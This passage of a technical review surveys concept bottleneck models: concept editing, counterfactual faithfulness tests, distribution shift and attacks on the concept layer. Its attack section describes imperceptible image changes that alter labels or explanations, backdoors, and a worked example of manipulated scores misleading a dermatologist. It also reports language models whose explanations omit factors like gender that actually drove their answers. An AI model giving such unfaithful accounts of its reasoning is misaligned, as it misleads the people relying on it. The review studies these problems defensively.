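Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) note in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* that a later study repeated the experiment, and they describe pruning by people as only slightly less effective than fine-tuning. That is too generous, since pruning achieved about half the gain of fine-tuning. The experiment did show that people can choose useful edits quickly and without new data. But the models were small and trained on 50 photographs per class. It is also easy to see that a cat is not part of a keyboard, and much harder to judge whether a model should rely on a particular texture in a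 skin lesion.

### Removal followed by retraining

Enouen and Galhotra argue that removing concepts alone may not be enough, because the remaining concepts may carry part of the removed information, and a model that relied heavily on the removed concepts may perform badly without them. Ordinary retraining may not help, because the training photographs still contain the misleading correlation. Their method, CBDebug, therefore changes the training data in three steps after a person has marked the unwanted concepts.

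1. The old model scores every training image for the marked concepts, so nobody has to annotate the images.
2. The program weights the images so that the marked concepts no longer predict the label. To do this, it makes a copy of the data with the labels shuffled and trains a classifier to tell the copy from the original. If the classifier gives an image and its label a probability η of coming from the shuffled copy, the image receives the weight η ÷ (1 − η).
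3. The program blends pictures of the marked concepts into some images, mostly those with low weights, and keeps the labels unchanged.

To see how the weights work, suppose the clinic with the rulers has 1,000 training photographs, half of them melanomas. Rulers appear in 450 of the 500 melanoma photographs and 50 of the 500 benign ones. After shuffling, each of the four combinations would contain about 250 photographs, so a melanoma with a ruler gets a weight of 250 ÷ 450 = 0.56, and a benign mole with a ruler gets 250 ÷ 50 = 5. Weighting the other two combinations the same way gives each of the four a total weight of 250, so the ruler no longer predicts the diagnosis. But the 50 benign photographs with rulers now have a large influence on the new model, and a few unusual images among them could distort it. Blending rulers into other benign photographs makes the model depend less on those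 50.

Six computer science graduate students marked concepts for two kinds of model, a post-hoc CBM and PIP-Net, whose concepts are small image patches learned from the training data. The tasks were to tell waterbirds from landbirds in images where the background usually indicated the answer, and cats from dogs in images where the indoor or outdoor setting usually did. The table shows accuracy on the worst group, such as waterbirds on land.

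| | PIP-Net, birds | PIP-Net, cats and dogs | Post-hoc CBM, birds | Post-hoc CBM, cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Removal only | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Removal and ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

Simply removing concepts made both post-hoc CBMs worse. Enouen and Galhotra suspect this happened because the models had only about 10 to 30 concepts, compared with 100 to 200 in PIP-Net, and had neglected useful ones in favour of the background. After ordinary retraining, the post-hoc CBM for birds gave large weights to "water" and "bamboo", which replaced background concepts that users had removed. After CBDebug, its top five concepts for each class all described parts of the bird.

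The results varied considerably across sessions, with a standard deviation of 16 points for the post-hoc CBM on birds. For that model, weighting the images without blending did slightly better (55.6%) than the full method. The students also often disagreed about which concepts to remove, especially from the post-hoc CBMs, which present concepts as words. Pairs who edited the same post-hoc CBM agreed on only 51% of concepts for birds and 45% for cats and dogs, compared with 98% and 82% for PIP-Net.

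The most relevant test for a dermatology clinic used ISIC, a collection of skin-lesion images in which rulers, hair, gel bubbles, ink markings and other features can mislead a model. A language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, marked the concepts. The researchers measured the area under the ROC curve, which is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect ranking, on test sets designed to expose reliance on these features. The original model scored 39.3%, worse than guessing. Removal alone raised the score to 41.7%, and CBDebug raised it to 58.0%, with a standard deviation of almost 12 points. Even the CBDebug model ranked lesions only a little better than chance, so no clinic could use it. The concept list for this test consisted of textures and eight clinical concepts, so it apparently had no "ruler" entry to remove.

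*Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) and its successor *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) approximate retraining with less computation. They use influence functions, which estimate how a model's parameters would change if the training data changed. To delete a concept, the method holds the concept's output at zero, estimates the new values of all the other parameters and then drops the unused ones. For a linear head, holding a concept at zero has the same effect as leaving it out. Unlike pruning, the method also adjusts the remaining weights. But it approximates a model retrained on the same photographs, so the problem that Enouen and Galhotra found with ordinary retraining probably applies here too.

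### A memory of past corrections

An alternative is to leave the model's parameters unchanged and reuse corrections people have already made. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2024) adds a memory to a CBM. Whenever a person corrects the concepts predicted for an image, the memory stores the correction along with the image's internal representation, taken just before the last layer of the concept detector. For a new image, the program finds the nearest stored representation. If the distance is below a threshold, it applies the stored correction. Otherwise, the model predicts as usual. The developers set the threshold as high as they can without letting the reused corrections lower accuracy.

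The researchers simulated the corrections with true concept values. In one test, the model had to classify coloured handwritten digits as odd or even after learning to rely on a colour cue that was misleading in the test. The memory raised accuracy from 68.6% to 74.9% overall, and from 20.1% to 85.9% on the images to which it applied a stored correction. Fine-tuning on the same corrected examples did better overall, at 88.1%. When the difficulty was instead a digit that was rare in training, the memory did better, with 94.0% against 91.8% for fine-tuning.

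On CUB, the memory raised accuracy from 64.8% to 69.1%, while fine-tuning reached 74.7%. The test was easy in one respect, because the researchers stored corrections for the original test photographs and then applied them to altered copies, such as blurred or recoloured ones. This shows that the memory can apply corrections to new versions of a stored photograph, but a clinic would need corrections that carry over from one patient to another.

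The memory can also flag images that resemble past mistakes for human help. On a version of CUB in which a coloured patch revealed the species during training, the memory separated right from wrong predictions better than the model's confidence did, with an area under the ROC curve of 85.1% against 77.4%.

A wrong correction can now affect many patients. Steinmann and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but point out that users can inspect the memory and delete an entry, which is difficult after fine-tuning. The memory would not solve the ruler problem either, because it is designed for errors in the concept detector. The detector correctly identified the ruler, but the head gave that concept the wrong weight.

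### Passing an edit to a black-box model

A clinic may already use an ordinary network without named concepts. *Intervening in Black Box* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that uses a temporary CBM to change such a network.

1. The program finds classes that the network often confuses with each other.
2. It trains a CBM with a linear head to imitate the network's outputs for those classes. A language model supplies the concept names.
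3. Using each concept's contribution to the outputs, it identifies concepts that count against the correct class or in favour of a wrong one, and sets the most harmful weights to zero.
4. It trains the original network to match the edited CBM on the confused classes and its own earlier outputs on all others.

Across five datasets of flowers, birds, aircraft and everyday objects, accuracy rose by about one point on average and by up to 2.64 points, from 80.92% to 83.56%. The researchers also ran the procedure with randomly chosen concepts. In the six comparisons they report, removing the selected concepts raised accuracy over the original network by 0.72 points on average, while removing random ones raised it by 0.30. Some of the gain therefore seems to come from the extra training rather than the choice of concepts.

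In one example, the network had mistaken a sword lily for a bougainvillea, and the program removed the concept "prominent spadix in the center of the flower". This left the concept with a weight of exactly zero in the CBM, but the measured importance of the related image feature fell only from 0.11 to 0.05, so the network still used the feature about half as much as before. Ratings from thirty paid volunteers suggest that people also see the removed concepts as confusing cues. These ratings show that the edit was plausible, but they don't measure whether the network stopped using the cue.

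### Why the behaviour can survive the edit

The ruler can still affect the diagnosis after its weight is set to zero. Suppose the detector mistakes a ruler's tick marks for streaks, so that a ruler in the photograph raises the streaks score by 0.6. In the original head, the ruler added 3.0 through its own weight and 0.6 through the streaks score. After pruning it still adds 0.6, and after rescaling it adds 1.2, because rescaling doubled the weight on streaks. This effect isn't visible in the head's weights, so a reviewer would see a ruler weight of zero and conclude that the problem was solved.

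Leakage can have the same effect without any visual resemblance. Leakage measures may detect the extra information, but they do not show that it comes from the ruler. The cue can also remain in a hybrid model's unlabelled channel or a CEM's hidden vectors.

An edit can also remove useful information. If the concept named "ruler" responds to any straight edge, deleting it may remove information about a lesion's border. And if the list has no concept for rulers, the reviewer can only delete concepts that happen to respond to them, which also removes whatever else those concepts detect.

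The most direct check is to photograph the same lesion with and without a ruler, or remove the ruler digitally, and compare the model's diagnoses. If the predicted probability of melanoma still changes with the ruler, the model still uses it, regardless of what the weights are.

### What an editing experiment should measure

Accuracy on ordinary test photographs can make a successful repair look like a failure. Suppose a model diagnoses melanoma only when it finds a ruler. On photographs distributed like the clinic's 1,000, it is right 90% of the time. If nobody uses rulers, it calls every lesion benign and is right for half of a balanced set. If the pattern reverses, with rulers beside 90% of benign moles and 10% of melanomas, it is right only 10% of the time. A repaired model might score 80% in all three settings, which is ten points worse on the ordinary test but much safer for a clinic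 that uses rulers differently. An experiment should report all three figures and how the diagnosis changes when only the ruler changes.

A test of concept editing should also count the cases that the edit breaks, separately for each kind of error. Enouen and Galhotra report a clear trade-off on a task of recognising blond hair in portraits, where gender was the misleading cue. CBDebug raised accuracy on the worst group from 8.7% to 51.3% but lowered average accuracy from 76.2% to 68.7%. For melanoma, a missed cancer is worse than an unnecessary referral, so an average over both could hide an increase in missed cancers. The test should compare the edit with random removal of the same number of concepts and with ordinary retraining, because either can change accuracy by itself. It should also include several training runs, because the results vary so much.

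It is still unclear whether the person could have found the fault unaided. Yuksekgonul and colleagues asked participants to remove concepts that might harm the model in the real world, and the display limited the search to one class and ten concepts. Enouen and Galhotra explained shortcut learning with the example of wolves in snow, and they deliberately put potentially misleading concepts on the post-hoc CBM's list. A dermatologist in a clinic would not get these hints. A more realistic experiment would mix faulty models with sound ones without telling participants which is which, and record how often they remove a concept that the model should have kept. Some participants should see only the model's mistakes, without the concepts, since people might notice the rulers in the misdiagnosed photographs anyway.

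## Counterfactual tests of faithfulness in language models

A writer can change one fact or judgement in a text, leave the rest alone, and compare the model's outputs, much like comparing diagnoses of the same lesion with and without a ruler. An explanation is faithful in this sense if the effects it claims for concepts match the effects of changing those concepts in the text. For example, if it claims that a concept had a large effect on the output, changing that concept should change the output by a similar amount.

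### The causal concept effect

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, define the individual causal concept effect as the change in a model's output when one concept changes and everything else about the situation stays the same. In practice, they estimate it from a text x and a rewritten version x′:

effect = f(x′) − f(x)

Here f gives the model's score for each class. The average over many such pairs is the causal concept effect for a dataset. Comparing reviews that praise the food with reviews that criticise it would not isolate the effect of food, because restaurants with good food may also have good service.

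In their toy example, a review praises the lobster and the decor but complains about a rude waiter. To alter only the judgement of the food, a writer changes "excellent lobster" to "terrible lobster". Suppose a classifier then gives these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

| | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent lobster | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Terrible lobster | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
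| Measured effect | +0.5 | +0.1 | −0.6 |
| Effect claimed by the explanation | +0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

The explanation's estimate of the effect has almost the right direction but is far too small. Abraham and colleagues use three measures of error, which treat this mistake differently. Cosine distance compares only the directions of the true and estimated effects, and is a nearly perfect 0.01. The difference in length compares only their sizes, 0.79 for the true effect and 0.14 for the estimate, and is 0.65. Euclidean distance depends on both direction and size, and is also 0.65. A reader of this explanation would wrongly conclude that the food hardly mattered, so a good cosine score alone is not enough to show that an explanation is faithful.

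### Restaurant reviews rewritten by people

For the CEBaB dataset, crowd workers rewrote 2,299 OpenTable reviews. Each rewrite changed how the review described one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) to positive, negative or not mentioned. This produced 15,089 texts in total. Five workers then labelled the four aspects of each text, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, the majority label for the edited aspect matched the intended change.

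People also rated the rewritten reviews, so the dataset shows how each change affects human ratings as well as a model's predictions. The table gives the average change in star ratings from people and from BERT when an aspect goes from negative to positive. BERT is an early language model, trained here to predict the ratings.

| Aspect | People's ratings | BERT's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
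| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

BERT reacts about 45% more strongly to service than people do. A faithful explanation of BERT has to give service a weight of 1.42, even though the human weight of 0.98 is more sensible.

Abraham and colleagues tested six methods that estimate concept effects without access to the rewritten reviews. They also tested a simple baseline that finds a different review with the desired combination of aspects and uses the model's output for that review. In the lobster example, it could use any review with bad food, pleasant decor and poor service. The baseline performed best overall, and only two of the six methods matched it on any of the three measures. All six explain an ordinary classifier from the outside, so the result does not show how a CBM would perform.

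### Rewrites from a known causal model

Human rewrites of a restaurant review only approximate what the reviewer would have written after a different meal. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) instead generate the texts in *LIBERTy* from equations, so they know how each concept arises. The three datasets are interviews with nurses at risk of workplace violence, forum posts about symptoms, and personal statements from job applicants. GPT-4o writes each text from a list of concept values, a template and a short description of the person.

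In the nurse data, age and years of experience each have three bands, numbered 0 to 2. The equation for experience is

experience = 0.8 × age + noise

rounded and kept between 0 and 2. To change a nurse's age, the program works as follows.

1. It keeps the random noise, the template and the personal description from the original interview. Suppose the noise is 0.1 and the nurse is in the youngest band. Her experience is then 0.1, which rounds to band 0, or four to nine years.
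2. It sets her age to the oldest band, 2.
3. It recalculates everything that depends on age. Her experience becomes 1.7, which rounds to band 2, or 20 to 25 years.
4. GPT-4o writes the new interview with random sampling switched off.

The measured effect of age therefore includes the effect of the added experience, whereas the reviewers' edits in CEBaB were meant to leave the other aspects unchanged.

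Toker and colleagues compared eight explanation methods on five models. The best method searches for similar texts that have the desired concept value, using a network trained on the same task to judge similarity. Its average error was 0.34, where 0 is perfect. Its "order-faithfulness", or how often it ranks two concept changes in the same order as their measured effects, was 0.74. The method did best on DeBERTa, the same type of network it uses for the search, with an error of 0.16. On GPT-4o, the model closest to current practice, the error was 0.48, much worse than the average.

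Earlier research had found that rewrites by a language model gave the best explanations on the restaurant reviews. In the new benchmark they had an error of 0.55 and an order-faithfulness of only 0.49. Toker and colleagues argue that language models had done well earlier because they edit text much as people do, and human edits were the standard. Some of the error may also come from wrong guesses about nurses, because the rewriting model had to guess how age affects experience in a constructed world whose equations it never saw. The benchmark does not measure whether a prediction would change if age changed and the other concepts stayed fixed, which a hospital might want to know.

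The benchmark also measures how strongly each model responds to a concept. A nurse's age had an effect of 0.30 on GPT-4o's response, compared with 1.15 in the equations that generated the data. Because the 0.30 describes the model's behaviour, an explanation of GPT-4o that reported a small effect of age would be faithful.

### Concepts that a model cites as its reasons

A language model can also write its own explanation, naming the concepts behind its answer. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70%. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

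To measure such omissions, the researchers have a second language model list the concepts in each question and then remove or change them one at a time. They collect 50 answers to each version and use the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how much the distribution of answers changes. The faithfulness score is the correlation, across concepts, between this effect and how often the explanations cite the concept.

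On 30 medical exam questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. The uncertainty was about 0.3 in either direction, so the ranking of these three older models is not firmly established. One question described a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers (0.32), but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

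A good overall faithfulness score can hide an important omission. GPT-3.5's explanations scored 0.72 on a question about which of two volunteers, one rich and one on a low income, was incompetent. The explanations always mentioned the men's tasks, which had an effect of 0.37 on the model's answers. They mentioned the men's wealth only 2% of the time, though its effect was 0.28. For a decision about people, a list of omitted concepts is more useful than the correlation behind the overall score.

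*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) tests concepts inside the model by switching off features that are active both when a model answers directly and when it writes out its reasoning. Across five language models, the features active in the two settings overlapped considerably, but their effect on the answer varied, and the written reasoning did not always mention the features that influenced the answer.

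### Language models with a concept bottleneck

In a CBM with a linear head, the output follows from the concept scores by construction, so rewriting the input mainly tests the concept detector. Suppose a model rates restaurant reviews by this invented formula:

stars = 1 + 2 × food + 1 × service + 1 × ambiance

For the lobster review, the scores are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8, which gives 3.7 stars. Changing the review to call the lobster terrible changes the scores to 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, which gives 2.4 stars. The food score accounts for 1.0 of the 1.3 stars lost. The ambiance score accounts for the other 0.3, although the words about the decor didn't change. The sum is correct both times, but the ambiance score evidently also depends on words about food.

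Developers of such models have mostly run other tests. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) connects named concept units to the layer that chooses the next word. The model's accuracy at detecting concepts was within one percentage point of that of a Llama 3 model trained directly for the task. The paper also evaluates the readability of the generated text and tests steering by setting a unit such as "sport" to a high value and checking whether the model then writes about sport. Successful steering shows that the unit can influence the text, but it does not establish that the unit responds only to sport, or how much the unit contributes to text generated without steering.

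In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) classify articles from text alone or from text and images. Their training loss includes a penalty that grows when a concept score contains more or less information about the label than the concept's annotation does. They also replace the linear head with a sum of curves that a reviewer can plot, one for each concept and class. On AG News, a text-only collection, their smaller model was 90.6% accurate, the same as a model without a bottleneck. The smaller model's task leakage was 0.005, compared with 0.028 for an independently trained CBM.

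"Faithful" in their title means that the model detects concepts accurately and leaks little. The low leakage score is partly expected, since training minimised nearly the same quantity. Better evidence comes from correcting concepts on a set of news articles with photographs, where only their model improved consistently. However, the "true" concept values for that set are similarity scores computed by other models, so any errors in those scores also affect the correction test. The experiments do not include rewriting an article to see whether, for example, the "athletic performance" score responds to athletic performance.

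### Typed decision models

In September 2026 the company TypeSafe released Jev, a model that answers questions without writing text. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Typed Decision Models*, define the type. The developer supplies an input, one or more questions and a fixed list of options for each, and the model returns a probability for every option. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) writes the probability of option j as

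pⱼ = exp(zⱼ / T) / Σₗ exp(zₗ / T)

where zⱼ is the model's score for the option and T controls how evenly the probabilities are spread.

*Measuring What Matters* points out that a system that applies a rule to these answers is a CBM, with the questions as concepts and the rule as label head. For example, a support desk might ask whether a customer has the Enterprise plan and whether the message requests a refund, and escalate the case if both probabilities exceed 0.5. A supervisor could then see which answers led to the escalation. *System 1 agents* (2026) applies the idea to software tools. A program turns the inputs a tool requires into questions and assembles the answers into a command. If the same value is matched to two inputs, the program asks the model which input it belongs to and accepts the answer only if its probability is at least 0.7.

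Early evaluations mostly concern performance. Tang and Zheng reviewed 28 papers from the first nine days after Jev's release and found that its clearest gains were in speed and cost. *Decision Models* (2026) separately measures whether an answer is one of the permitted options, whether it is correct, and how far off a numerical score is. A model can do well on all of these measures without following the criteria the developer wrote.

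Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, test whether models follow the definitions of their answer options by rewriting the question instead of the input. Each option has a short name, such as "escalate", and a definition that states when it applies. If a model follows the definitions, renaming the options "A" and "B" should not change its choice. On generated support tickets where only the definitions contained the rule for choosing, the neutral names raised accuracy by 15 percentage points. When the names contradicted the definitions, one model's accuracy fell to 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

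The cause was how the software presented the options. Three of the four open models tested receive each option's name along with its definition, and all three were affected. The fourth, VON, receives only the definition and gave the same answers whatever the names were. Adding contradictory names to VON's input reduced its accuracy from 85% to 23%, and removing the names from the other three models' inputs eliminated the effect. All four models also failed to account for negation in yes-or-no questions, so changing "has the Enterprise plan" to "does not have the Enterprise plan" might leave the answer unchanged and reverse the rule's decision.

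These results concern faithfulness because a supervisor who took the written definition as the reason for the answer would often be wrong. They may not apply to Jev, which the researchers did not test, but any developer can run the check by asking the same question twice with different option names.

### Where the test breaks down

A rewrite may change more than the intended concept. Calling the lobster terrible can make the praise for the decor sound sarcastic, and a new sentence may differ in length or style. To control for this, researchers can paraphrase the text without changing any concept and measure how much the output changes. They also need to rerun the identical input, because some models' outputs vary even when the input stays the same. One study that Tang and Zheng reviewed found that up to 1.33% of Jev's decisions changed between two identical runs.

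Changing one concept at a time can also miss an effect. Suppose a model recommends admission to hospital if a note mentions either low blood pressure or a slow pulse, and the note mentions both. Removing only one doesn't change the recommendation, so each has a measured effect of zero, and an explanation that correctly cites them looks unfaithful. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when concepts are correlated, and suggest changing several at once.

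The test covers only the concepts on its list. The restaurant data has four, and price is not among them, so an explanation could estimate all four effects correctly and still leave out price, even if price determined the rating. *Measuring What Matters* also classifies the dataset's concept labels as noisy, partly missing and subjective. When a language model writes the list, as in *Walk the Talk?*, the test leaves out any concept the model overlooks.

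The true effect of a concept is seldom known outside constructed data. Toker and colleagues argue that realistic data is unnecessary because faithfulness concerns what the model does, not how the world works. Their argument justifies comparing explanations on their texts, but a model may respond differently to real hospital notes. To test this, a hospital would need clinicians to rewrite a sample of its own notes and a second group to check which concepts had changed.

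## Distribution shift and attacks on the concept layer

A concept-based model can pass the tests described so far and still fail when a clinic buys a new camera. Most of those tests use images from the same source as the training images, but in use the lighting, equipment and patients change. Researchers call this difference between training data and later data a distribution shift.

Average accuracy can hide failures on some inputs. If 2% of a clinic's photographs come from the new camera, and the melanoma model is right on only 40% of these but 95% of the others, its overall accuracy is still 93.9%. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) repeats the pruning experiments on MetaShift and provides a real example. Over six shifts, a linear CBM had an average accuracy of about 78% after pruning. But in one of the six, beds appeared with cats in the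 training photographs and with dogs in the test photographs, and pruning the "cat" concept cut accuracy on beds to zero.

The diagnosis, the concept scores and the reviewer's corrections can fail separately. A poor photograph may change the diagnosis while the concept scores barely move, or change the score for streaks without changing the diagnosis. The reviewer may also correct every score and still get a wrong diagnosis, although the same corrections would have worked on a clear photograph.

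### Leakage poisoning

Corrections should be especially useful on unfamiliar images, since a radiologist can often read a noisy x-ray that confuses a network. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, tested this by adding random black and white specks to test photographs. On one dataset, CUB with only a quarter of its 112 concepts, a CEM identified 74.4% of the birds in clean photographs but only 24.1% when the noise covered 5% of the pixels.

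After the researchers corrected every concept, a plain CBM was equally accurate on clean and noisy photographs, but the CEM was still significantly less accurate on the noisy ones.

In a plain CBM, a correction replaces the whole score, so none of the noise remains in it. In a CEM, the corrected vector still depends on the noisy image. The vector's hidden information helps on clean images, but noise pushes the vector outside the range the head was trained on, and the correction doesn't bring it back. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. Hybrid models have the same problem because corrections don't change their unlabelled units. Corrections can also do harm on familiar images, but in leakage poisoning the noise has made the hidden information itself misleading.

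The plain CBM is immune to noise after full correction only because its label no longer depends on the image. On clean photographs, this model identified only 56.5% of the birds because it could use little beyond the short concept list.

The researchers propose as a minimum standard that, after any set of corrections, a model should be at least as accurate as the best possible classifier given only the corrected concepts. If a model fails this standard, a clinic would do better to ignore the image and use the corrected concepts alone.

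Their remedy, MixCEM, splits each concept vector into a fixed part and an image-dependent part, and shrinks the second part when the model is unsure of the concept:

c⁺ = fixed vector + (1 − H(p)) × image-dependent vector

H(p) is the entropy of the predicted probability in bits. It is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when p is 0.5. If p is 0.02, 86% of the image-dependent part is kept. If noise moves p to 0.2, only 28% is kept, and at 0.5 none is. The vector for "absent" works the same way. During training, the program also drops image-dependent parts at random and penalises errors made using only the fixed parts, so the head learns to predict without the image-dependent ones.

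On clean photographs with the short CUB list, MixCEM was as accurate as the CEM, at 74.5%. With 5% noise it identified only 29.7% of the birds, so it was also unusable without corrections. Its gain over the CEM was larger after corrections. The researchers report an improvement of up to about 48% on noisy animal photographs, using a tenth of the usual concepts. MixCEM usually met the minimum standard, but it fell short on CIFAR-10 and for a few corrections on a set of portraits.

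The method relies on uncertainty as a warning sign. Concept predictions became less certain on noisy images, but a detector that wrongly labels a printed mark as streaks with high confidence would let nearly all the image-dependent information through. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues acknowledge that poisoning may persist when a shift makes a concept unreadable even to an expert, since nobody can then correct the prediction. Their simulation avoids this problem by taking corrections from existing annotations, however noisy the image is.

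Corrections can also fail without poisoning. *Measuring What Matters* examines a probabilistic CBM that replaces a corrected concept with a learned vector for "present" or "absent". If the detector cannot recognise a concept, training makes the two vectors nearly identical, so the correction changes almost nothing.

In his later defence of leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga grants that such safety concerns are legitimate but treats shortcut learning as a problem with deep networks in general. That reply does not apply to poisoned corrections, because an ordinary network has no concept corrections to poison.

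### Attacks on labels and explanations

Someone who would gain from a wrong result may deliberately alter an image in ways too small for a person to see. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) points out that these models learn both concepts and labels, so an attacker can target either. The choice of target affects what a reviewer could notice.

A CBM's label may change while its explanation stays the same. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) compares a CBM with a standard classifier on CUB and a second image dataset, under random disturbances and under edits meant to change named concepts. The CBM's label was less robust than the standard classifier's, but its concept scores changed little even when the edits targeted up to ten concepts. Scores should stay stable when a disturbance is irrelevant, but if the edits really changed ten properties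 of the bird, the scores should have changed too. A reviewer would then see an outdated explanation next to a new label.

In a plain CBM with a linear head, the output cannot change much unless the concept scores do. The concept weights in the melanoma model add up to 4.5, so if no score moves by more than 0.05, the logit moves by at most 0.225. Only patients whose probability was between about 0.44 and 0.56 could cross the referral threshold. A CEM has no such limit because of its hidden vectors. The reviewer might see no warning in its explanation and would have to rely on her own reading of the image.

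Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, studied the reverse case, in which an attack changes the explanation but not the label. On handwritten digits, birds and knee x-rays, they showed that tiny image changes can remove concepts from the explanation, add false ones, or both. In their medical example, the arthritis grade stays the same but the score for bone spurs becomes very high, which might lead a doctor to prescribe drugs or surgery for a problem the patient does not have. As the researchers expected, jointly trained models were more vulnerable than sequentially trained ones, because joint training makes spurious links between concepts and labels more likely. They also report that training on manipulated images made the concept scores more robust.

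Monitoring label accuracy would not reveal such a change, but a reviewer who compares the scores with the image might notice it. *Birds look like cars* (2025) similarly argues that backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a model, could be much easier to discover in a CBM because a person can check named concepts against the image. The paper suggests that more sophisticated attacks could target concept embeddings and automatic concept labelling.

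Correcting one false concept score can make a prediction worse if another goes unnoticed. Suppose a melanoma patient's image gives scores of 0.9 for streaks, 0.8 for dots and 0.1 for veil, and the model predicts a melanoma probability of 0.59. After the image is manipulated, the scores are 0.1 for streaks, 0.8 for dots and 0.7 for veil, but the probability is still 0.59. The dermatologist sees that there is no veil and sets that score to 0. If she doesn't notice that the streaks score is also wrong, the probability falls to 0.26 and the clinic no longer refers the patient.

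Claims about defences also need checking. Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, measures how far the concept scores must move before the label changes, and trains models to increase that distance. The abstract reports an increase from 0.46 to over 4,200, with accuracy within 2.2% of the baseline. But in the paper's results table, accuracy fell from 72.2% to 61.6% at that distance, and the recommended setting reached a distance of only 14.3, with 70.2% accuracy.

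The larger figure, 4,200, is also hard to interpret. The model has 312 scores between 0 and 1, so the Euclidean distance between two sets of scores can be at most √312, or about 17.7. If the paper uses that distance, as its formulas imply, 4,200 cannot be the smallest change that alters the label in a model that still distinguishes species. The experiments cover only 15 bird species, and Sridhar leaves medical concepts to future work.

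### An audit of concepts in retinal images

Concept scores can also be wrong without an attack. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), a language model judged whether the concepts a vision network activated matched the image. The concepts matched less often on shifted images than on familiar ones. The paper tested automatically extracted concepts, not CBM scores.

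Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptSMILE*, propose an audit that works with any system that outputs concepts. The program divides an image into regions, blacks out different combinations of them and records how each concept score changes. It then fits a second model, called a surrogate, that predicts these changes from the masked regions. The audit measures five properties:

- Attribution accuracy is how well the regions that matter most for a concept match the places where the concept appears.
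- Fidelity is how well the surrogate predicts the changes in the concept scores.
- Faithfulness is the correlation between how strongly a mask affects a concept's evidence and how much its score changes.
- Stability is the overlap between the explanations before and after someone adds an irrelevant mark to the image.
- Consistency is how little the results vary when the audit runs again on the same image.

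The researchers audited MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, and Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model that answers questions about them. They used 40 retinal photographs from four public datasets, with 50 masked versions of each. The concepts were lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The table gives the range of stability across the four datasets after the researchers added a date or a hospital logo. A stability of 1 means the explanation did not change.

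| Concept | MedSAM, date | MedSAM, logo | Qwen2.5-VL, date | Qwen2.5-VL, logo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesions | 0.43–0.60 | 0.25–0.51 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.67–1.00 |
| Blood vessels | 0.66–0.72 | 0.25–0.43 | 0.60–1.00 | 0.43–1.00 |
| Optic disc | 0.96–0.98 | 0.45–0.99 | 0.43–0.67 | 0.43–0.67 |

A single stability figure for either system would hide these differences. Faithfulness also depended on the concept. Qwen2.5-VL's correlations for blood vessels ranged from 0.57 to 0.71, and all were statistically significant. MedSAM's correlations were significant for only three or four of the twelve combinations of concept and dataset, depending on how the audit weighted the masked images.

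The surrogate explained about 85% of the variation in MedSAM's responses and 51% of the variation in Qwen2.5-VL's. These figures measure how well the surrogate imitates each system, not whether the system recognises lesions correctly. For MedSAM's lesion concept, attribution had a below-chance area under the ROC curve on all four datasets. Several attribution figures for Qwen2.5-VL match fidelity figures elsewhere in the paper to four decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

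Mollapour and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. No clinicians took part, and black patches do not resemble anything that happens to a real retina. The audit covers only the concept scores and involves no diagnosis or correction. The researchers had to leave out Google's Gemini because their many queries with altered images apparently triggered the provider's restrictions. A hospital auditing a commercial model might meet the same obstacle.

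### Noise in the concept labels

Errors in the training annotations can weaken a model before any shift occurs. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that even moderate noise in the concept labels significantly reduces task accuracy, interpretability and the benefit of interventions. Schmalwasser and colleagues, by contrast, found that random errors did little harm to concept accuracy. They trained only a concept layer on a frozen network, which may have memorised fewer individual errors than a fully trained network would.

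Concept accuracy can also miss part of the harm from annotation errors. If annotators enter the wrong value at random in 20% of cases, a detector perfectly calibrated to their labels will report 0.8 when streaks are clearly present and 0.2 when they are clearly absent. With a cut-off of 0.5, every answer is still right, but the reviewer sees uncertainty caused by the annotators' mistakes rather than by the mole's appearance. MixCEM would treat those scores as uncertain and suppress 72% of its image-dependent information, even on clear photographs.

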